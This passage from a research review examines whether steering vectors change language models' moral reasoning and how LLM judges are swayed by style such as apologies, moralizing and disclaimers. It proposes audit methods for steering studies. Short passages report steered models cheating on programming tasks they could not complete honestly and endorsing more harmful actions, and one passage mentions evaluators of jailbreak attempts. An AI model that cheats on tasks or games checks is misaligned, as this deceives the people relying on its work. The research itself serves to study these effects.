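Berg and Lulla conclude that the second set changed only what the model said about itself. But in their tests on moral dilemmas, the same features raised the share of harmful actions that the model endorsed from 20% to about 50%. Steering with the first set in the kind direction also raised it, to nearly 40%. The dilemmas may have been sensitive to any disturbance of the model, or the everyday scenarios may have missed a real change. These two measures gave conflicting results even though neither needs a judge, so a gap between a judge and one such measure does not necessarily mean the judge is wrong.

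Steering can also make behaviour worse while the wording stays calm. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors while it worked on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. Steering away from "calm" made the model cheat more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic did not ask a judge to rate the ethics of these responses. A judge that relied on tone would probably object to the outbursts and miss some of the composed cheating, while one that checked the code could catch both.

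## Does an ethics vector change a particular moral view or just add ethical talk?

In the most direct test, steering did not produce the requested moral view. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built vectors for two rival ethical theories and found that swapping one for the other made almost no difference. Telling the model in words which theory to apply made a large difference. It is less clear that the vectors added ethical talk, because they hardly changed the grades at the strengths used in the main experiment. Another group reports that steering can switch a model between the same two theories, but it used a different kind of edit and mostly measured which theory an answer names.

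Steering studies usually compare steered answers with unsteered ones, and sometimes with answers steered by a random vector. If the tested vector's answers score higher than both, the vector has an effect that an arbitrary disturbance of the model does not, but it may not be the effect the vector is named for.

Suppose researchers build a vector for Kantian ethics by contrasting the instruction "apply Kantian ethics" with a neutral instruction. The vector contains two differences between the instructions: whether they ask for an ethical theory, and which theory they ask for. Steering with it might make answers more Kantian, or it might make them more like moral philosophy in general, which could raise their grades for both Kantian reasoning and rival theories.

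This problem is different from style bias, and from the result in Sun and Zhang's games, where ratings improved more than choices did. A judge unaffected by style would still correctly report a gain in Kantian reasoning, but it would be wrong to conclude that the vector controls Kantian reasoning specifically.

### Testing a vector against its rival

Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, while act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. The two theories disagree when a lie would save a life, but in many cases they give the same advice. Both might tell you not to deceive a friend, Kantian deontology because deception treats the friend merely as a means and act utilitarianism because the lie would do more harm than good. In these cases, you can tell which theory an answer follows only from the reasons it gives.

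Xu and Sun tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They took dilemmas from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions, and from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark with detailed grading criteria written by moral philosophers. On 64 dilemmas, they recorded each model's activations under two instructions. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and its reasons, and the other also named and defined one of the theories. The vector for that theory is the average difference between the two sets of activations. They also tried two other methods, which gave almost the same directions.

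They then steered the models on new dilemmas, and a judge, Qwen3.5-27B, graded every answer for both theories. For each theory, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard the answer used, how the answer applied that standard to the case, and how well the standard supported the conclusion. The grade is the total divided by six, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

In the competing-target test, the control for a vector is the vector built in the same way for the rival theory. Call the Kantian vector k and the utilitarian vector u, and write K(k) for the average Kantian grade of answers steered with k. The specificity of each vector is

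Spec(K) = K(k) − K(u)

Spec(U) = U(u) − U(k)

and the test reports the average of the two. Here is an invented example.

| Steering | Kantian grade | Utilitarian grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Each vector raises its own theory's grade by at least 0.17 over unsteered text, but either vector would have produced almost all of that gain. Spec(K) is 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.03 and Spec(U) is 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02, for an average of 0.025. A comparison with unsteered text alone would miss this and suggest that both vectors work.

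Averaging Spec(K) and Spec(U) matters because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose k adds 0.10 to both grades and u adds 0.04 to both, so neither vector raises its own theory's grade more than the other's. Spec(K) is then 0.06 and Spec(U) is −0.06, but their average is correctly zero.

Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale, which they had already chosen as the smallest gain that would make a vector useful. They then tested whether the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average specificity fell below that margin. This is stricter than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen just because there is too little data.

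The test also cancels any style bias that affects both vectors equally, but not bias from differences in how they change style. For example, a Kantian vector might add the word "duty" while a utilitarian one adds "welfare". A judge that rewarded this vocabulary would find a difference even if the reasoning had not changed. So a vector that fails the test probably does not control its theory, although one that passes might control only the theory's vocabulary.

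### Instructions separated the theories and vectors did not

The table applies the same measure to instructions and vectors. A value of 1 would mean that the two theories' grades separated completely.

| Model | Instructions naming a theory, 8 dilemmas | Vectors, upper bound, 8 dilemmas | Vectors, estimate, 32 dilemmas | Vectors, upper bound, 32 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
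| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Adding a definition of the theory to the instruction gave similar results, from 0.80 to 0.98. The upper bounds for eight dilemmas are the highest across the three recipes and both steering strengths, 1.5 and 3. The results for 32 dilemmas, including the original eight, are for the simplest recipe at a strength of 3.

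Some pairs of vectors produced identical answers. This judge always gives the same grade to the same text, so these pairs have a specificity of zero. At a strength of 1.5, the share of identical pairs was 20% for Llama, 19% for OLMo and 59% for Qwen. At a strength of 3, it was 5%, 8% and 31%. With Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. With Qwen, most were identical to the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed the text.

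Identical answers alone cannot settle the question, because the other pairs still need a judge. Even for Qwen, where 59% of pairs are identical, we can conclude only that the average difference is at most 0.41.

Qwen's unchanged answers also point to a weakness in the main experiment. The steering strength was only between a sixth and a half of what Xu and Sun call the natural norm, the size of the average difference the instruction itself makes to the activations. In 14 of the 15 cases they checked, the two grades together changed by less than 1/12, and any two vectors that change the grades so little will look interchangeable.

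Stronger steering is therefore a better test, but its results are less clear. At the natural norm, the average specificity of the standard vectors was 0.02 or 0.03 in every model. At twice that norm, it was 0.06 for Llama, 0.14 for OLMo and 0.05 for Qwen, and the uncertainty was too large to rule out a difference of 1/12 in any of the three. OLMo's result exceeds that margin, but its text had deteriorated by then. The result is also odd because the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian grade, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. All of these differences were much smaller than those produced by instructions.

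In one example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either raise the matter with the student or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and each vector changed a few phrases but neither grade. Under the Kantian instruction, the answer scored 1.00 for Kantian reasoning and 0.00 for utilitarian reasoning. All four answers recommend talking to the student. The study's grades cover only the reasons a model expresses, so they can't show whether the vectors changed what the models recommend.

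### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them:

k = s + d and u = s − d

Here s is the average of the two vectors and d is half the difference between them. If the vectors have equal length and their cosine is c, then d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosine was between 0.85 and 0.90 in the three models, so d accounts for 5% to 8%. By this measure, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors have more than 90% of their content in common.

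Xu and Sun interpret the shared part as a request to apply some ethical theory. To check this, they recorded activations under an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and under the neutral instruction with a paragraph of irrelevant text added. The shared part resembled the effect of the unnamed-framework instruction more than that of the irrelevant text, so a longer prompt alone does not explain it. Vectors for three other theories, including virtue ethics, had the same large component.

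The shared part may not be specifically ethical, though. Xu and Sun also compared instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective, and the part those two shared had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the shared ethical part. A model might represent both as something like "answer from a stated point of view". *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* offers a different interpretation. It reports that across 13 open models and six moral systems, each system had a distinct direction, but the directions could substitute for one another in steering. It attributes this to a shared signal of endorsement, which would be closer to moral approval than to a request to take a point of view.

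Both interpretations rest mainly on the geometry of activations, and the results of steering with the shared part fit them less well. A vector that only adds ethical reasoning should not favour Kantian or utilitarian answers. But steering with the shared part alone, at its natural norm, moved answers toward the Kantian side in every model, by between a seventh and a third as much as instructions did. Random vectors of the same size also did this, by about a tenth as much as instructions, because they lowered the utilitarian grade without changing the Kantian one. The shared part was clearly different from a random vector only in OLMo. So there is good evidence that the ethics vectors are nearly the same, but weaker evidence that what they share adds ethical reasoning.

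*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found less overlap than this between moral directions. It trained classifiers to find directions in OLMo models for separate moral foundations, which are basic kinds of moral concern. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that the high overlap comes partly from building each vector against a neutral instruction.

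The same thing can happen outside ethics. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors named after different traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. The vectors for persistence and for attitude to risk each changed autonomy more than twice as much as it changed its own trait.

### Opposite tones were easier to separate

Xu and Sun also used this method to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and for these it worked. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice the natural norm, their average specificity was 0.28 for Llama, 0.22 for OLMo and 0.28 for Qwen, all above the margin. These scores were between 25% and 40% of those achieved by instructing the models to write in each tone.

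This shows that the test can detect a difference when there is one. It also matters for style bias, because tone is largely style. The method changed these models' tone but could hardly move them from one moral theory to the other, so researchers who steer for ethics should expect their vector to alter tone at least as easily as moral reasoning.

The comparison is not quite fair to the ethics vectors, because optimism and pessimism are opposites while Kantians and utilitarians agree about a good deal. Comparing two tones that are not opposites, such as formal and friendly, would be more informative. The separation was also weaker at the natural norm, where Llama's tone vectors, at 0.05, did not reach the margin.

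### How far to trust the judge

Xu and Sun tested their judge on altered answers. Padding an answer or repeating its text changed the grades for applying a theory by less than a limit they had set in advance. An answer that only named a theory or reasoned about a different dilemma got no credit for applying the theory. An answer with its Kantian argument inverted got no credit for applying the theory or for supporting its conclusion.

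These are good checks because a steered answer that mentions "the categorical imperative" without using it should not count as Kantian. They do not test whether apologies, warmth or general moral remarks affect the judge. The study therefore provides no evidence that style biased its judge, and some evidence that a few kinds of padding and name-dropping had little effect on the judge's decisions. The study's main finding does not depend on style bias.

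A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, regraded 720 answers from each model. Its grades led to the same conclusion as the first judge's for every instruction and vector it graded in the main experiment, but the two judges' grades for individual answers often differed.

| Model that wrote the answers | Correlation between judges, Kantian grades | Correlation between judges, utilitarian grades |
|---|---|---|
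| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The judges probably used different definitions of Kantian reasoning. Most of these answers came from gentle steering and differed little from one another, so random differences in grading probably explain some of the disagreement, but the judges agreed much better on the utilitarian grades for the same answers. Claude's Kantian grades were also lower by 0.26 to 0.39 on average. The first judge may have counted general moral language as Kantian. It gave a generous 0.83 to the unsteered answer about the cheating student, which appeals to fairness and due process without stating any Kantian principle.

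The judges' disagreement limits what we can conclude, as does the fact that no human graded the answers. For OLMo and Qwen, the judges disagreed even on whether the vectors had raised or lowered the utilitarian grade. They did agree that the two vectors had similar effects. A judge with an imprecise concept of Kantian reasoning might miss small differences between the vectors, but it would be unlikely to miss one as large as the instructions produced.

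### Steering that seems to switch between theories

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much more success with the same two theories. They looked for places inside a model where processing shared by both theories divides into separate branches, and blocked the branch that leads to the unwanted theory. They tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence reason beginning "From a utilitarianism perspective" or "From a deontology perspective". The table shows the percentage of reasons that named utilitarianism.

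| Model | No steering | Steered toward utilitarianism | Steered toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 84 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 82 | 60 | 14 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 59 | 91 | 14 |

Steering moved two of the models a long way in both directions. Vicuna became less utilitarian whichever way the researchers steered it, but a more elaborate version of the method corrected this. That version also let the researchers set a target percentage, and Llama 2's results were usually within five percentage points of the target.

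The percentages measure which theory the model names, and the method may act on the name itself. To find the processing units for each theory, Yuan and colleagues looked for units that align with the first part of the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology" in the model's output. People then checked 100 answers from each of two models and found that the reason matched the named theory in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. But the name comes before the reason, and a model that has just written "From a deontology perspective" will probably continue with a deontological reason even if the steering changed only that word.

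Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They asked Llama 2 to choose between never violating rights or duties (option A) and maximizing welfare (option B), without naming either theory. It chose welfare every time when the steering target was 100% utilitarian, 47% of the time at 50%, and never at 0%. This suggests that the steering affected more than the model's use of the theories' names. However, the test used only one general question and the options kept the same letters, so a shift toward one letter would produce the same results.

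Labeling an answer with a single theory also hides any mixture of theories in it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) had a judge divide credit among five ethical theories at each of four steps in a model's reasoning. The same theory received the most credit at every step in fewer than 18% of cases. Xu and Sun's two grades could show that steering made an answer both more Kantian and more utilitarian, which a single label could not.

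The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues derived their steering from the contrast between the theories, which leaves out much of what the theories share. Xu and Sun tried a simpler version, steering with the separating part d alone. At its natural norm it did no better than a random vector, but at larger norms it had 25% to 40% of the effect of instructions before the text deteriorated too much. Xu and Sun did not try blocking branches inside the model, so they have not shown that Yuan and colleagues' method fails.

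Xu and Sun also tried to find out why instructions work so much better than vectors. They copied the internal state of the prompt's last word, at every layer, from a model that had received the instruction into one that had not. That state should have carried whatever summary of the instruction the model had formed by then, but copying it reproduced at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. Their explanation is that a model keeps using the words of the instruction as it writes, and a vector doesn't supply any words.

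The closest evidence on verdicts is *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026). Shi found a direction that separates questions about rules ("Given the social rule that...") from questions about consequences, and steered Qwen 2.5-7B along it. This shifted the model's verdicts on whether actions were acceptable about 2.3 times as much as random vectors did. Xu and Sun object that Shi had no competing vector as a control, and Shi's results give the objection some support. Steering one way made "acceptable" more likely for all four kinds of question in the benchmark, including those where the correct answer was "unacceptable".

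Shi argues that steering does not just make the model more accepting in general, because on ten specially written pairs of questions it corrected three verdicts about rules and changed none about consequences. But the model's leaning toward "acceptable" also rose on the consequence questions, and most of those verdicts were already right, so steering had few to correct. Shi claims only that the direction tracks how a question is framed. Even this link may partly reflect phrasing, since a simple keyword search recognized the framing of newly worded questions more often (75%) than a classifier using the model's activations (59%). Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, likewise found that classifiers for ethical theories depend partly on the wording of benchmark templates.

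## Can a judge be blinded to style?

A judge can be only partly blinded to style. Better grading instructions can nearly eliminate the effect of a sentence that used to skew a judge's scores, and they add almost nothing to the cost of grading. Methods that hide more, such as rewriting every answer in neutral prose, can remove content along with style, and there is little evidence on how well any of these methods work for moral advice. Researchers can also measure how much the style added by steering changes their own judge's scores, and subtract that amount from the result.

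### Telling the judge to ignore style

Zhou and colleagues added fixed passages to stored replies and had GPT-4o-mini judge them under two sets of instructions. The longer set already told the judge to grade content, not tone, and warned it about replies that refuse and then comply. The shorter set, a content-only rubric, told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for "specific, convincing, actionable harmful content".

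The table gives the flip rates in percent. The noise floor was 0.5% with both sets.

| Added text | Longer instructions | Content-only rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before a harmful reply | 19.9 | 1.7 |
| Remark on ethics before a harmful reply | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Disclaimer before a harmful reply | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Pretend reasoning before a harmful reply | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Lecture after a refusal | 0.4 | 2.3 |

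The rubric removed most of the errors on harmful replies. It is unclear which change helped, because the two sets also differ in length and in how they define a refusal. The rubric may have made the judge a little more likely to mistake a stern refusal for a harmful reply (last row), but that difference could be due to chance.

A rubric for harmful requests can name something concrete to look for, but "Ignore tone and rate how ethical this answer is" still leaves the judge to decide what counts as ethical. For the example about Sam, who skipped work and claimed to be ill, a better instruction would be to grade only whether the answer advises lying to the manager.

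Another approach is to name the bias to the judge. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two ways of doing this with three recent judges. In the first, they warned the judge before it compared two answers. In the second, the judge critiqued its initial choice for signs of the bias and then chose again. The table shows how often two of the judges picked the correct answer to factual questions, in percent.

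| Misleading feature | Claude Opus 4.6: no help / warning / critique | Gemma 4 26B: no help / warning / critique |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Polished formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

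The critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias that Yin and colleagues tested. It was weakest on invented citations, where it corrected 28 of Claude's 106 wrong choices and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude's critique identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labeled the choice unbiased.

These results may be too optimistic for steering. In the tests of citations, confidence and formatting, the misleading feature was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that reacted to the warning by marking down every confident answer would have scored well. If steering makes answers both better and more moralizing, a judge that overcorrects will miss some of the improvement. A test for overcorrection would need to include the feature on correct answers too.

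Asking the judge to reason or giving it detailed criteria is less reliable. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 0.49. But when Soumik combined reasoning with a five-part rubric and showed each pair in both orders, the score was 0.73.

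### Asking narrower questions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing "Which answer is safer?" with specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. This approach has had some success in safety testing. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared methods for judging whether an attempt to trick a model into giving harmful help had worked. A method that splits the harmful request into smaller criteria wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another. Methods that asked for a single overall judgment generally did worse.

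The best-known checklist for moral reasoning is MoReBench, which uses criteria written by moral philosophers. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is a weighted total. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared models' ordinary answers to 100 dilemmas with grading criteria that the same models wrote for those dilemmas. They found that the score depends heavily on the kind of answer the model writes.

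| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Score for a list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |

Claude's lead over Llama shrinks from 17 points to 3. Llama can name most of the moral considerations when asked for a list, though someone who saw only the first column might conclude that it overlooks many of them.

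Style alone does not explain this effect. The instructions asked for at least 20 criteria, so the lists probably contained more points than the ordinary answers. The judge also decided whether an ordinary answer met the criterion, but for a list it decided whether any item expressed the same underlying point, even as a negation or a failure to avoid, which seems easier to satisfy. On the benchmark's negative criteria, which describe faults, an ordinary answer gets credit for avoiding the fault, while a list has to mention it. This probably made it harder for the lists to score well, so it is unlikely to explain their higher scores.

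The result still matters for steering because a vector that makes a model list more considerations could greatly raise its checklist score without improving how it weighs them or what it recommends.

The wording of the checklist can also make scores depend on style. Zhu and Lazar found that many human-written criteria required a particular way of speaking, with words such as "honestly", or combined several requirements. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite any criterion that was too specific and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes, which altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria. The average score of the same answers, from 13 models, rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Three leading models' scores rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the rewritten criteria and hardly changed on the rest.

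If a criterion requires an answer to state a duty "explicitly", steering that makes a model more emphatic can earn the point without any new moral insight. Criteria can also be too easy. A score of 96.3 leaves a steered model almost no room to score higher, so a checklist like this could miss a real improvement.

### Using a panel of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined their 11 judges into three panels that decided by majority vote. One panel contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller models. The third, which they called "Strong", consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these models because their judgments agreed with people's and were resistant to added wording, and because they had opposing biases.

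The Strong panel was much less sensitive to added wording than most individual judges, and did better than the other two panels. But it still favoured apologies and was affected by the order of the answers. It agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, against 71% for Llama 3 70B alone, so its advantage was robustness, not accuracy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant selected its members using results from the same tests, which may make the panel look better than it would on new data.

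The individual results suggest that the apology bias survived because two of the panel's three judges favoured apologies, which was enough to decide the vote. Apologies had almost no effect on the third judge, Command R Plus. The panel was better balanced on order, since Llama tended to favour the first answer and Claude the second.

Suppose an apology fools each of three judges with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it fools the majority is

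3p² − 2p³

When a single judge's error rate p is 0.2, the panel's error rate is 0.10, or half as high. When p is 0.6, the panel's error rate is 0.65, which is worse than a single judge's. Real judges' errors are probably not independent, because the judges are trained on similar text, so panels are less useful than the formula implies.

When judges give ratings instead of votes, a panel's style sensitivity b is the average of its members' sensitivities. It is zero only if some members penalize the style as much as others reward it.

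Panels are most useful when judges have different weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' opening refusal often fooled GPT-4o-mini but hardly ever fooled Qwen-Plus or Claude Haiku 4.5, so a majority vote of the three would rarely be wrong. Anyone who already knew this could use Claude alone instead of a panel.

### Removing or rewriting the style

A more direct approach is to change the text before the judge sees it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, do this for answers to harmful requests. One model splits an answer into pieces, keeping disclaimers separate from instructions, and another picks out the pieces that bear on the request. Two more models score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection is revised until its quality stops improving:

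quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

β sets the penalty for irrelevant text. The final judge sees only the selected pieces and the original request. JailMeter made 9 errors on 330 human-labelled answers, an accuracy of 97.27%.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the method solves the problem of apologies, since Huang and colleagues removed answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" from the test set because most methods handle them easily. The method may also work less well for ethics. A disclaimer is clearly separate from instructions for making a weapon, but a remark about honesty is relevant to a question about whether to lie, so the filter might keep it.

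The alternative is to rewrite every answer in the same style. The best tests of this approach come from work on self-preference, judges' tendency to favour their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge answers to reading-comprehension questions, and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. Human raters confirmed on 500 examples that the replacements had not changed the answers' quality.

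Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competing model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They attribute this to the answers still reaching different conclusions: without differences in style, the judge relied more on which conclusion matched its own. In ethics grading, hiding style could similarly give more weight to the judge's own moral views, which may be better than rewarding apologies but would still be a bias.

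*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports a better result from a different procedure, in which a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in the same humorous or attractive style. One measure of self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ in other ways, but it seems sensible to have a model other than the judge rewrite both answers.

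Rewriting also can't fix errors that have little to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges graded real students' maths answers less accurately than answers written by models. Changing the surface style of the students' answers did not close the gap.

### Does the rewritten answer still say the same thing?

A model told to change only the style of a reply may also change its content. In one example, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, whose benchmark tests twelve judge biases, had a model improve the formatting of the worse of two replies to a user who wrote "I want to argue with you". The model turned the reply into an informative guide to productive arguments. That made it the better of the two, so they discarded the example.

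Rewriting an answer in a neutral style can also delete its point. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes two prompts for hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence in a peer review. The first removes hedges and emphatic adjectives, among other things. The second also forbids recommendations, imperatives and any evaluative stance, so advice to add an experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is missing.

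That is reasonable for its purpose but would be a serious problem for moral advice, because it can remove the recommendation. "Back up the story" and "Don't back up the story" could both become "Backing up the story would involve telling the manager that Sam was ill." Even the milder prompt could change the meaning, because "this may be wrong" and "this is wrong" are different moral claims.

Such losses are hard to detect automatically. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, tested eight measures of whether a rewrite preserves content. The usual measures compare the words or meaning of the original and the rewrite, and are not designed to distinguish a deliberate change of style from a loss of content. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a good measure has to account for the intended style change. For a steering study, it is probably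 safer to have people check a sample and record whether the verdict, the facts and the help given are the same.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a way to give two answers the same style. A model writes both in the same words, except for a marked passage containing the essence of each, and a check tests whether anything outside the marks reveals the decision. This works well for short factual answers, but for moral advice it would also remove the reasons for each decision, so the judge could no longer grade those reasons.

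### Adjusting the grades afterwards

Researchers can also leave the text alone and correct the grades statistically. The standard example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which adjusts a benchmark where a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

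P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(a + b·Δz + d)

where a is the model's advantage over the baseline, Δz is the difference in length, d depends on the instruction, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. To get the adjusted win rate, one sets Δz to zero and averages over the instructions.

If a is 0.4, b·Δz is 0.8 and d is zero, the unadjusted win rate is σ(1.2), or 77%. The adjustment removes b·Δz, which lowers the win rate to σ(0.4), or 60%. It raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena later introduced a similar "style control" for its own votes, which covers formatting as well as length.

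The higher correlation shows that the adjusted ranking is closer to users' preferences, but their votes on refusals suggest that users are a doubtful standard for safety. The adjustment also assumes that, for a given model and instruction, the regression leaves out nothing that makes longer answers better. This kind of assumption is risky when steering improves the verdicts and adds moralizing at the same time, as the first section explained.

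Steering can also change style too uniformly. If every steered answer has exactly two more moralizing sentences than its unsteered counterpart, the regression can only estimate the sum a + 2b. A real improvement and a biased judge would then produce the same choices, as in Xu and colleagues' proof.

### Showing the judge an honest alternative

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, gave the judge a second answer for comparison instead of hiding style. Their method, JUSSA, uses a steering vector to produce a more honest version of an answer and shows it to the judge beside the original. The judge scores both, but only the original's score counts.

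The flattery test used a small Gemma model's comments on 300 poems. For each poem, the model wrote one comment after being told to answer objectively and another after the user said they really liked the poem. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored each comment for flattery from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the second comment scored higher than, the same as or lower than the first.

| What the judge saw | Higher (correct) | Equal | Lower |
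|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| Each comment with its steered alternative | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both original comments together | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

JUSSA's gain came from breaking ties. When the judge gave different scores, it was right about 97% of the time with or without the alternative. The method also seemed to help on manipulation. For that test, the researchers wrote prompts for 13 kinds of manipulative answer and derived the steering vector from a single example of one kind.

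However, flattery scores rose for the objective comments too, though by less, so scores given with an alternative can't be compared with scores given without one. The result also doesn't show that the judge ignored style, because putting an enthusiastic comment next to a less enthusiastic one makes the difference in tone obvious, and tone is part of what makes a comment flattery.

Side-by-side comparison could make style bias worse in a study of whether steering improves ethics, because when two answers give the same advice, even a small preference for apologies can determine which one the judge picks.

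### An audit for a steering study

Since no method reliably hides style, a steering study should measure how style affects its judge's grades. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding their fixed passages to the replies being graded, grading them again and reporting the flip rate beside the main result. A steering study would do better to add the wording that its vector produces, because a judge's reaction to one sentence poorly predicts its reaction to another.

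In the first section's hypothetical example, a judge adds 4 points for each moralizing sentence. Steering raised the average grade from 54 to 66 and the average number of moralizing sentences from one to three. The researchers don't know in advance how many points the judge adds per sentence, but they could find out as follows.

1. Grade a sample of the answers several times without changing them. This gives the noise floor. Suppose the average grade moves by no more than 0.4 points between runs.
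2. Measure how steering changed the style. Count moralizing sentences, apologies and disclaimers, and compare length and tone. The people or programs doing this should not know which answers are steered.
3. Add the steered style to the unsteered answers. Here that means inserting two moralizing sentences like those in the steered answers. People should check that the verdict, facts and help have not changed.
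4. Remove the extra style from the steered answers, with the same check.
5. Grade all four versions with the same judge and instructions, in random order.

| | One moralizing sentence | Three moralizing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered content | 54 | 62 |
| Steered content | 58 | 66 |

The two extra sentences raise the score by 8 points (reading across), far more than the noise floor. With the same amount of moralizing, steering raises it by 4 points (reading down). The study should report those 4 points as the improvement left after accounting for moralizing, alongside the original 12.

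The remaining 4-point improvement needs an error margin. Suppose the researchers compare steered answers with restyled unsteered answers to the same 200 prompts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 1.9 to 6.1 points. With only 50 prompts, it would be about −0.2 to 8.2, and the study could not rule out that style explained the whole rise.

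Real results will probably be less tidy. If the steered answers scored 62 instead of 58 with one moralizing sentence, the improvement would be 8 points in the first column and 4 in the second. The judge's sensitivity to style would depend on the content, so the study should report both figures instead of averaging them. Adding equally long but morally neutral sentences to another copy of the answers would also help show whether the judge is reacting to the moralizing or just to the extra length.

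The same comparison works for safety labels, using the share of answers labelled safe. Researchers should measure the noise floor on both the original and the altered answers, because added wording can make a judge's labels less stable.

The audit only accounts for the style that someone measured and copied. Moralizing sentences are easy to insert, but making an answer slightly warmer throughout requires rewriting the whole text, with the risks described above. If the audit missed added warmth, the 4-point remainder is still too high if the judge rewards warmth and too low if it penalizes it.

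### When a warning is part of the answer

A rubric instruction to ignore disclaimers makes sense when someone asks how to build a weapon, because no disclaimer makes the instructions safe, but it could be a serious mistake for medical advice. Suppose someone asks how many sleeping pills to take, and steering makes the model add a needed warning about alcohol. A judge following the rubric might give no credit for the warning, and a filter like JailMeter's might remove it because the question was only about the dose.

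The researchers could make the same mistake in the audit. If they classify the warning as style and it raises the grade by 6 points, they will subtract all 6 and conclude that steering achieved nothing.

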